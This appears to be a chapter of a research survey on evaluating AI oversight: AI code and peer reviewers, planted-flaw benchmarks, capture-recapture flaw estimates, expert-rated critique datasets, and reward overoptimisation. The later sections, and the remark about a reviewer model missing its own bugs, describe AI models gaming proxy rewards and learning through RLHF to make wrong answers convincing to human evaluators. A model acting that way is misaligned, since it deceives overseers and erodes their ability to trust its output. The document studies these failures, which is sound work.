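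Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, and over 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive. Both numbers can be collected without paying for ratings, and both reflect the opinions of people who know the code. But the share of comments that developers act on can differ from the share that are correct. A developer may ignore a correct comment to meet a deadline, or make a harmless change in response to an incorrect one because that is quicker than arguing. The reactions also come only from people who chose to leave them.

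OpenAI also compared uptake by who had written the code. Developers acted on 46% of comments on pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and on 53% of comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. But the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and it might learn to write bugs that it doesn't notice. Uptake can't rule this out, because a bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment to count. The lower rate for Codex's code might reflect worse comments, or people caring less about code they did not write.

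Measured uptake also depends on how a study defines it. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,791 comments by AI reviewers on Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its discussion as resolved. By that definition, developers or their tools resolved about 71% of the comments by the three main reviewers. By contrast, the paper cites earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but the projects and tools also differed.

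The strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included a ready-made code change. Long and complex comments were resolved less often. A company could therefore raise the resolution rate without its reviewer finding any more bugs, either by adding a button that applies the suggested change or by not reporting bugs that need long explanations.

Marking a comment as resolved doesn't mean that anyone fixed the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) uses the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. A developer reformats the commented line without changing what the function does. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Another fixes the problem completely, but then a change elsewhere in the code brings it back. Alenezi built artificial histories like this and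 tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. Where the problem was still present, the rule marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. Real projects may have many fewer such cases, since the histories were designed to contain them, but they show why a changed line is weak evidence of a fix.

Some companies go further and treat uptake as ground truth. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from the coding-agent company OpenHands, defines the precision of the company's review bot as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporated, and its recall as the share of all incorporated suggestions that came from the bot. A bug that neither the bot nor a human reviewer mentioned lowers neither score. The bot also gets perfect precision on any pull request where it makes no suggestions. This is reasonable when the code is fine, but the bot gets the same score when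 it has missed a serious bug.

Outcomes after release measure more directly whether oversight achieves its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer cases of code needing a bug fix after it was merged, though they give no figures. They also warn that engineers may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. If people then check less themselves, more bugs get through even though the AI reviewer's precision and recall stay the same, and only a count of later failures would reveal this.

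Such counts also need a fair comparison. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines risk scores, AI review and automatic checks to approve code changes. Changes approved by RADAR were later reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR is meant for low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. To measure how much the review itself contributes, Meta could send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

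## The AAAI-26 conference: asking authors and reviewers which reviews are better

Developers can test a program, and they often find out later whether it breaks. Scientific papers rarely get such a check, so people who want to know whether a peer review was good usually ask those who read it. In 2025 a large AI conference, AAAI-26, did this for AI and human reviews of the same papers.

AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones.

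The system used OpenAI's GPT-5, now outdated, and read each paper in five stages, looking for weaknesses in its story (the problem and claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per review, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

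Each AI review was labeled as such and gave no score or recommendation. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers, and people made all the acceptance decisions.

### Who answered, and what they preferred

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review they saw, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Responses from | About AI reviews | About human reviews |
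|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members and area chairs | 129 | 446 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

Biswas and colleagues report no response rate, but the 575 author responses about AI reviews covered at most 2.5% of the papers. Participation was voluntary and unpaid, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents selected themselves. Respondents also tended to be optimistic, with 57.8% saying they had expected the AI reviews to be useful, slightly more than the 53.9% who then found them useful.

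Nine of the statements allowed a comparison between AI and human reviews. The AI reviews did better on six, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The table shows the AI reviews' five largest leads and the three criteria on which they did worse. For faults, a negative number means respondents saw more of the fault in AI reviews.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
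|---|---|
| Accurately identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Makes technical errors | −0.22 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | −0.38 |

So respondents thought the AI reviews both found more errors and made more, the same trade-off that OpenAI saw in CriticGPT's longer critiques.

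Authors were less positive about what the AI review added to the human reviews. Only 34.4% agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had omitted, and 37.6% disagreed. This is consistent with the +0.61 for new points, because a point can be new to an author but unimportant, or also appear in a human review. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

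### What such a survey can establish

The survey is good evidence that many respondents liked the AI reviews, but much weaker evidence that those reviews were better, partly because of how Biswas and colleagues averaged the responses. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and the main results pool all responses. Suppose authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review 0.5, whoever wrote it. The AI reviews would then average 0.36 and the human ones 0.17, a lead of almost 0.2 with no difference in quality. Biswas and colleagues also calculated the gaps within each group and found larger ones among authors, so the preference doesn't come from pooling alone. But the sizes in the table could be substantially wrong if authors are generally harsher or kinder than committee members.

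Respondents also knew which review came from an AI. This could have helped the AI reviews, since 55.6% of respondents said the reviews exceeded what they had expected from AI, and people may be generous to something that surprises them. But some respondents objected to AI reviewing on principle, which could have hurt the AI reviews. Hiding the source, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, removes this problem. King and Worthington (2026) also hid the source in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, and both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred newer AI reviews to those of well-paid experts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth.

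Authors know their own papers well, but they also want them accepted. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects their ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference. It compared pairs of reviews that the same author had received on the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair had similar lengths and similar ratings from people other than the authors. Across 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on a seven-point scale.

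At AAAI-26 the human reviews came with ratings that could get a paper rejected and the AI reviews didn't, so authors had less reason to resent the AI reviews. Many authors must also have been disappointed. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, a survey of authors' expectations at NeurIPS 2021, found that the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 25% of papers were accepted. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones. Li adds that journals often require authors to answer reviews point by point, but AAAI-26 did not require this for the AI review. Authors may have liked the AI reviews more because they could ignore the advice.

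Another problem is that the AI reviews' length may account for some of their lead on thoroughness. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either an original or a padded version. Padding raised the ratings for coverage by 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, which is more than the AI reviews' lead on any criterion at AAAI-26. The AI reviews weren't filler, but excessive length was among the most common complaints about them.

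Finally, the largest gap was on the statement that a review "accurately identified technical errors", but respondents could only report what they believed. An author may accept a false criticism that sounds expert, or dismiss a true one. Checking each criticism takes far more work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer. Even these specialists disagreed one time in seven about whether a criticism was correct.

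### Did the AI reviews change anyone's verdict?

The survey question most relevant to measuring oversight was whether the AI review had changed the committee member's evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Only 13.8% agreed, and 55.6% disagreed. Nobody knows whether the people who changed their minds moved towards the right answer. Every paper had an AI review, so decisions also couldn't be compared with those on papers without one.

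Newer designs are somewhat better. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, where reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own. Organisers can compare a reviewer's opinion before and after seeing the AI review, although reviewers will also be reading each other's reviews by then. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set up an experiment that randomly assigns participating reviewers, for each paper, to work with or without an AI model. This can show whether the AI changes reviews, but showing that it improves them still requires some way of knowing which flaws a paper has.

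### The benchmark of planted weaknesses

Biswas and colleagues approached that problem by planting the flaws themselves. To build their benchmark, SPECS, they had an AI model edit the source files of 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference. Each edit introduced one weakness, such as a missing baseline or a misinterpretation of the data. This produced 783 altered papers. The full five-stage review system and a simple single-prompt baseline each reviewed all of them. Another AI model then decided whether each review had explicitly identified the planted weakness. Two people checked 40 of these decisions and agreed that all but one were correct.

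Two people also looked at 35 of the planted weaknesses to see whether a reviewer ought to raise them.

| Type of weakness | Number planted | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system | Worth raising, according to both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
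| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full system caught 500 of the weaknesses and the single prompt caught 336, so working in stages helped. But no human reviewer took the test, so it can't show whether the AI reviews were better than the human ones. The test also doesn't count false claims.

More than a third of the weaknesses people checked were ones that at least one checker thought a reviewer should leave out. A system can therefore raise its score by nitpicking, which survey respondents listed among the AI reviews' main faults.

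Still, the system had similar strengths and weaknesses in the benchmark and the survey. In the benchmark, it caught the most weaknesses in correctness, and survey respondents gave it its largest lead for finding technical errors. It did worst on significance, and the most frequent complaint in the written comments was poor judgment of novelty and impact. Some of the misses on significance may come from flaws in the benchmark, since both people accepted only three of the seven significance weaknesses they checked. Others occurred because the system found a problem but left it out of the final review. Its significance stage caught 53% of these weaknesses, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

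Catch rates on planted errors also vary widely between systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open-weight reviewers tuned on machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors planted in real papers, including papers from their own field. On astrophysics papers, another publicly available reviewer caught 41%, and the best system caught about 71%.

### Why nobody knows the catch rate on real papers

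Experts can check every flaw a reviewer reports, but a catch rate also depends on unreported flaws, and nobody has a list of those.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) had to work around this. Its AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. To estimate recall, the study planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them. If it also found 60% of natural mistakes, the 60 papers contained about 440, and about 175 of those are still unknown. But natural mistakes can be easier or harder to catch than planted ones, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

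Planted errors have the opposite problem with precision. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) put five errors into each of 30 documents and counted any finding that didn't match one of them as a false positive, so spotting a real flaw that was already in the document lowered a reviewer's precision.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of animals they can't see by catching some, marking and releasing them, and setting the traps again. If many of the animals in the next catch have marks, the population is probably small. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains how this applies to software inspection, where each inspector's findings are a catch and a defect that two inspectors find is a recapture. Software researchers have used the method since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

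Suppose two reviewers read a paper independently. Reviewer A finds 20 flaws and reviewer B finds 15, with 10 in common. B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that B catches half of all flaws. If B's 15 flaws are half of the total, the total is 30. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and share *m*, the estimated total is

N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. Together the reviewers found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. We can also estimate, without an answer key, that A caught 67% of the flaws, B caught 50% and the pair caught 83%.

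Someone must first remove false alarms from the counts. If 4 of A's 20 flaws are false alarms that B didn't share, the estimate should be 16 × 15 ÷ 10, or 24. Someone must also decide when two criticisms describe the same flaw. In Kim and colleagues' data, 44% of one human reviewer's criticisms concerned a part of the paper that another human also criticised, but only 26% made the same point.

A harder problem is that the formula assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, or at least that the flaws A finds easily are no easier for B than the others. But reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws. Suppose the paper actually has 60 flaws, 20 easy to find and 40 hard.

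| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the paper | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A finds | 16 (80%) | 4 (10%) | 20 |
| B finds | 12 (60%) | 3 (7.5%) | 15 |
| Both find, on average | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The reviewers again find 20 and 15 flaws with about 10 in common, so the formula again gives 30. But the true total is 60, so about 35 flaws remain unfound instead of 5. Almost all the shared flaws are easy ones, so B appears to catch half of all flaws but really catches a quarter.

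If *a* and *b* are the chances that A and B find a particular flaw, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total × (average of *a* × average of *b*) ÷ (average of *a* × *b*).

When the same flaws are easy for both reviewers to find, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top and the estimate is too low. When the reviewers have different specialities, the estimate can be too high. If one checks only the proofs and the other mostly the experiments, they will share few findings however thorough they are. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs, so pairing a person with an AI could also make the estimate too high.

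Some statistical models allow for flaws that are harder to find than others, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends one of these for software inspections, with an estimator called the jackknife. For two reviewers, its simplest version adds half the number of flaws that only one reviewer found to the total number found. Here that gives 25 + 7.5, or 32.5, which is hardly closer to 60. Two reviewers provide too little data to estimate how much the difficulty varies. If they are likely to notice the same things, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

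Kim and colleagues' results show how much the Lincoln–Petersen estimate depends on the choice of reviewers. They compared each criticism in one review of a paper with each criticism in another. Two human reviewers made the same point in 3.4% of these pairs, and two AI reviewers did so in 20.9%. This share is *m* ÷ (*n*₁ × *n*₂), so the estimate is 1 divided by the share. For a typical paper, the human reviewers' overlap implies about 29 possible criticisms, and the AI reviewers' overlap on the same papers implies about 5. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms each, which probably led them to choose the same major ones. But a team that used two such reviewers to estimate how many flaws it had missed would conclude that it had missed almost none.

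## A dataset of rated arguments: judging critiques when there is no answer key

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual when nobody can look up the answer or knows an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether an objection to utilitarianism is right. Nobody can settle that by checking data or repeating an analysis, as scientists sometimes can with a criticism of a paper. Many questions about the risks of AI are also conceptual, so people will have to judge a lot of AI output on them without an answer key.

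The researchers propose rating arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, but its supporters and opponents often agree on which objections are serious. If the same is true of other disputed questions, expert ratings of critiques could stand in for the missing reference answers. A developer could then score an overseer, human or AI, by how closely the overseer's ratings match the experts'.

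The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings between them, and even a short critique usually took 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

### Seven scores for one critique

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
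| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to any argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
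| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from strength × centrality and adjusting for errors, insight and clarity |

One position in the dataset is a proposed counterexample to the old philosophical claim that facts about what is the case can never prove what ought to be the case: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain facts, but the conclusion is a moral claim.

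One critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This reads well but is wrong, because the premise only describes what she believes, and someone could accept it while thinking that Bertie ought to stay single. Three experts gave the critique full marks for centrality and clarity, but 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Claude Opus 4, a leading AI model at the time, gave it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

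According to another critique, the fault lies in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Anyone who accepts this premise must also accept her beliefs about what people ought to do, so it is implicitly a moral claim. All three experts gave this critique 1.0 for strength. Both critiques are clear and have the same conclusion, that the argument fails, so an overseer who checked only the conclusion would accept either one.

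Another position is an argument for approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. One of its several claimed advantages is that voters can be honest without thinking strategically. One critique of this claim uses the example of Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. Four raters gave this critique between 0.96 and 1.0 for correctness, but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because most of the argument for approval voting holds even if the critique is right.

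### Why correctness and importance need separate scores

A low overall rating can mean that a critique is false, or that it is true but hardly matters. A developer would need to fix these problems differently. A critique can also be mostly wrong and still matter. If nine of its ten arguments are wrong and the tenth refutes the position, it gets a low correctness score but keeps its full strength × centrality. An overseer looking for a fatal flaw would want to see that critique, though finding the good argument would take time.

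Criticisms that are true but unimportant are common. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label 23,215 criticisms of AI papers, most of them written by human reviewers. A criticism was sound if it relied on correct premises, and substantive if it raised at least a moderate concern about a main claim or its central evidence. On a sample, the model agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. About 45% of the criticisms were not sound, 28% were sound but not substantive, and 27% were both. Precision would therefore be 55% if only soundness counted, and 27% if a criticism also had to be substantive.

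Ryu and colleagues then trained a small AI reviewer, rewarding it for making sound and substantive criticisms and for covering those already known for each paper. When they removed the reward for soundness, the share of the reviewer's criticisms that were both sound and substantive fell from 47% to 13%. A developer who measured only coverage would have missed this decline, because the share of known criticisms the reviewer covered rose slightly, from 51% to 53%.

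Separate scores can also show that two reviewers have different strengths. GPT-5.2, one of the AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested, was correct less often than each paper's best human reviewer. But its correct criticisms averaged 1.61 for significance on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the human's. The limit of five criticisms per paper probably raised GPT-5.2's average, because human reviewers had no limit and could add minor points after the major ones.

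In the rated-arguments dataset, centrality works much like a severity weight for counted errors. Cooper and colleagues multiply it by strength to estimate how much of the whole position a critique refutes. If half of a position depends on the attacked claims and the critique half refutes them, it refutes a quarter of the position. Averaging the two scores would work badly, because the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia's belief, with a centrality of 1 and a strength of about 0, would score about 0.5 although it refutes none of the position.

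Multiplying also helps when raters disagree about what exactly a critique is attacking. These are the ratings of the critique of approval voting:

| Rater | Strength | Centrality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Finnveden | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Nguyen | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Oesterheld | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Finnveden's strength score is much higher than Cooper's, but their products of strength and centrality are almost the same. One rater may think the critique targets the narrow claim that voters needn't be strategic. Alice's case refutes that claim almost completely, but the claim matters less. Another rater may think the critique targets a broader claim, which matters more but is only slightly weakened. Cooper and colleagues found this so often that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about strength or centrality alone. Multiplying the scores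 does not remove every disagreement, since Oesterheld's product is still lower.

### Scoring a judge against the experts

Cooper and colleagues used the ratings to test AI models as judges of critiques, and the same method would work for human overseers with and without AI help. Their main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares critiques of the same position. Suppose an expert gives critique *i* a higher overall rating than critique *j*, so that *r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ. The judge's penalty for this pair is

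- 0 if the judge also rates *i* higher,
- (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) ÷ 2 if the judge rates them equally,
- *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if the judge rates *j* higher.

The error for a position is the sum of the penalties divided by the number of pairs, and the final score is the average over all positions. Here is an example with three critiques and two judges:

| | A | B | C | Pair in the wrong order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
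| Expert | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
| Judge 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | A and B | 0.4 ÷ 3 = 0.13 |
| Judge 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B and C | 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.03 |

Both judges put two of the three pairs in the right order. But Judge 1 failed to recognise the best critique, while Judge 2 swapped two that the expert thought were almost equally good. A gap of 0.1 might be noise in the expert's ratings, so it makes sense to penalise Judge 2's mistake less.

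Unlike a win rate, the weighted error needs expert ratings for comparison. It also measures the judge, not the critics, and gives large mistakes more weight than small ones.

Random ratings gave an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had an error of 0.080. Random ratings lose half of each gap on average, so the average gap between two critiques must be about 0.35. GPT-5's error was a little under a quarter of that gap. Adding pairs of nearly equal critiques would lower every judge's error even if no judge had improved, so errors from different sets of critiques are not comparable.

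The ranking error also ignores how high the ratings are. A judge who gave A, B and C ratings of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have a perfect score. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which adds up the absolute differences between the judge's scores and the expert's with these weights:

Each critique's score is 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue.

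If the expert found a critique too unclear to follow, only the overall and clarity scores count. For the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia's belief, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness. Weighted, these differences add up to 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, about three times the model's average of 0.242.

Comparing the ratings directly also has a drawback, because a judge can score well by rating everything close to the average. Only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error on overall ratings than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3.

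### How far the experts agreed

Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques. On the second measure, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

The researchers also ran a more careful test with 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason and not because others disagreed. The raters' average distance from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

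Discussion may not account for most of the improvement. Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but thought they added little. A team with little time might gain more by having people rate twice than by holding meetings. The final average is also a lenient standard, because it includes the ratings being tested and because people who talk for eight hours may come to agree for reasons other than being right.

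Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. All but three eventually shrank to 0.3 or less. One of the three concerned a critique of the position that poverty cannot make people less free because only active interference by others can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. This depends on an intuition that the raters did not feel equally. Cooper rated the critique's strength at 0.30, and three others rated it at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83.

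### One main rater and recognisable authors

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so most results measure agreement with one person. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, now called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of those critiques. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, reports LMCA scores as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy.

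The raters usually could not see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. In the original dataset, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the author's style without following the argument.

AI judges can also make the opposite mistake and overrate weak critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how Qwen 3.6-27B scored critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent style may have misled it, but the dataset's creators had also picked some model-written critiques because AI judges overrated them. After training on expert ratings, the model gave none of these weak critiques such a high score. It also kept its overall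 improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than particular phrases. Developers could check whether human overseers also overrate weak critiques more often when an AI wrote them.

### Winning a debate and sounding persuasive

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive debaters seemed with how often they won under formal rules. Thirteen students and nine AI debaters held 192 debates about British politics. The AI debaters were built from three models that are now outdated. A debater won if the opponent accepted the debater's original claim or withdrew their own. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

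When debaters were ranked by how persuasive readers found them, all nine AI debaters placed above all the students. In the ranking by debate results, a student came first and five of the top ten were students. That student ranked only 15th for persuasiveness, and the AI debater that readers found most persuasive ranked 13th by results. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41.

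Individual readers agreed little about which speaker was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.188. Yet left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers produced almost the same overall ranking. Each pair of debaters received 42 judgments, enough for much of the random disagreement to cancel out. Averaging does not remove a preference that most readers share, such as one for fluent prose, so even a very stable ranking can reflect something other than the quality of the arguments.

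The ranking by results is also an imperfect measure of logic. An AI debater lost only if it judged that it had conceded or withdrawn its claim, so it could avoid losing by being stubborn, and giving way to a good argument counted against it. Robinson and colleagues also ran no significance tests. Their study is reasonable evidence that seeming persuasive differs from winning under formal rules, but weak evidence that the AI debaters reasoned worse than the students.

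### Are arguments easier to rate than conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues think their results fit the view that rating arguments is less subjective than rating conclusions. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. But the researchers didn't measure how much raters agreed about conclusions in general, so there is no baseline for the agreement on critiques. They could test the view directly by asking the same raters how likely each position is to be true, before and after discussion, and comparing the spread of those answers with the spread of the critique ratings.

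Some of the agreement probably comes from easy cases, since many of the critiques are plainly bad. The raters found strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to determine precisely than those near either end, and a useful overseer has to judge critiques in that middle range too.

Other groups have agreed less, though their tasks and statistics differ too much for an exact comparison. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), crowd workers said whether they would recommend short arguments for use in a speech. Their agreement averaged 0.12 on kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts scored arguments on 15 dimensions, with alphas from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Raters therefore don't always agree more on narrow questions than on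 a general one. The higher agreement in Cooper's group may depend on having a few specialists, a long rubric and hours of discussion.

Whether people agree more about a criticism's correctness than about its significance depends on the statistic. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was about 80% for correctness, because the scientists judged most criticisms correct, and 42% for significance. After that correction, kappa is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82 and 0.44. The three experts who rated criticisms for Ryu and colleagues also agreed somewhat more on soundness than on severity, with average correlations of 0.64 and 0.56.

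Raters also cannot always keep their own views on the issue out of their ratings. If a position depends on the existence of God and a critique simply denies that God exists, raters have to take a side to rate the critique's strength and correctness. If they all share the same mistaken view, their ratings will agree closely, and there is no test suite to reveal the mistake.

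## Training on human approval: when evaluators approve more but answers do not improve

If the people rating a model's answers share a weakness, such as a liking for fluent prose, training on their ratings may teach the model to exploit that weakness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The measure here is approval, the share of a model's answers that evaluators accept as correct. If *q* is the share of answers that are correct, *f* the evaluators' false-alarm rate and *m* their miss rate (the share of wrong answers they accept), then

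approval = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*m*.

Suppose approval starts at 60%. Three very different changes would each raise it to 70%:

| | Correct answers | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| The model gets more answers right | 75% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| The model explains its correct answers better | 50% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| The model makes its wrong answers more convincing | 50% | 20% | 60% | 70% |

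Approval rates can rise because answers are more often correct, explanations are better, or mistakes are more convincing. The first two are progress and the third does harm, but a developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened. Training a critic to win side-by-side comparisons also rewards it for being convincing.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers rarely train directly on people's judgments, because asking a person about every answer costs too much. They use a proxy, usually a reward model that predicts what people would say. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy score means a lower true score. It describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed AI model stood in for the human raters, so that the researchers could calculate the "true" score. That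 score first rose in proportion to √*K*, where *K* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and then fell as training continued.

An imperfect proxy causes this problem when it overrates particular kinds of bad answer, because training produces more of whatever scores well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a harmless proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm.

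*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a bad case in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model's accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points. Its answers had also grown by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

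No people judged the answers in these experiments. A human reader might have noticed that the legal answers had become worse, which would have prevented further damage.

### Correctness, human judgment and the training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes a model better at fooling people. They distinguish three rewards that the same answer can earn:

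- **True correctness** (*R*\*) is what the developer really wants. An answer key or a full set of tests decides it.
- **Human judgment** (*R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ) is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- **The training reward** (*R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ) is the automatic proxy for human judgment.

They hypothesized that the proxy inherits people's weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit the proxy could also fool people, even though it never interacts with them during training.

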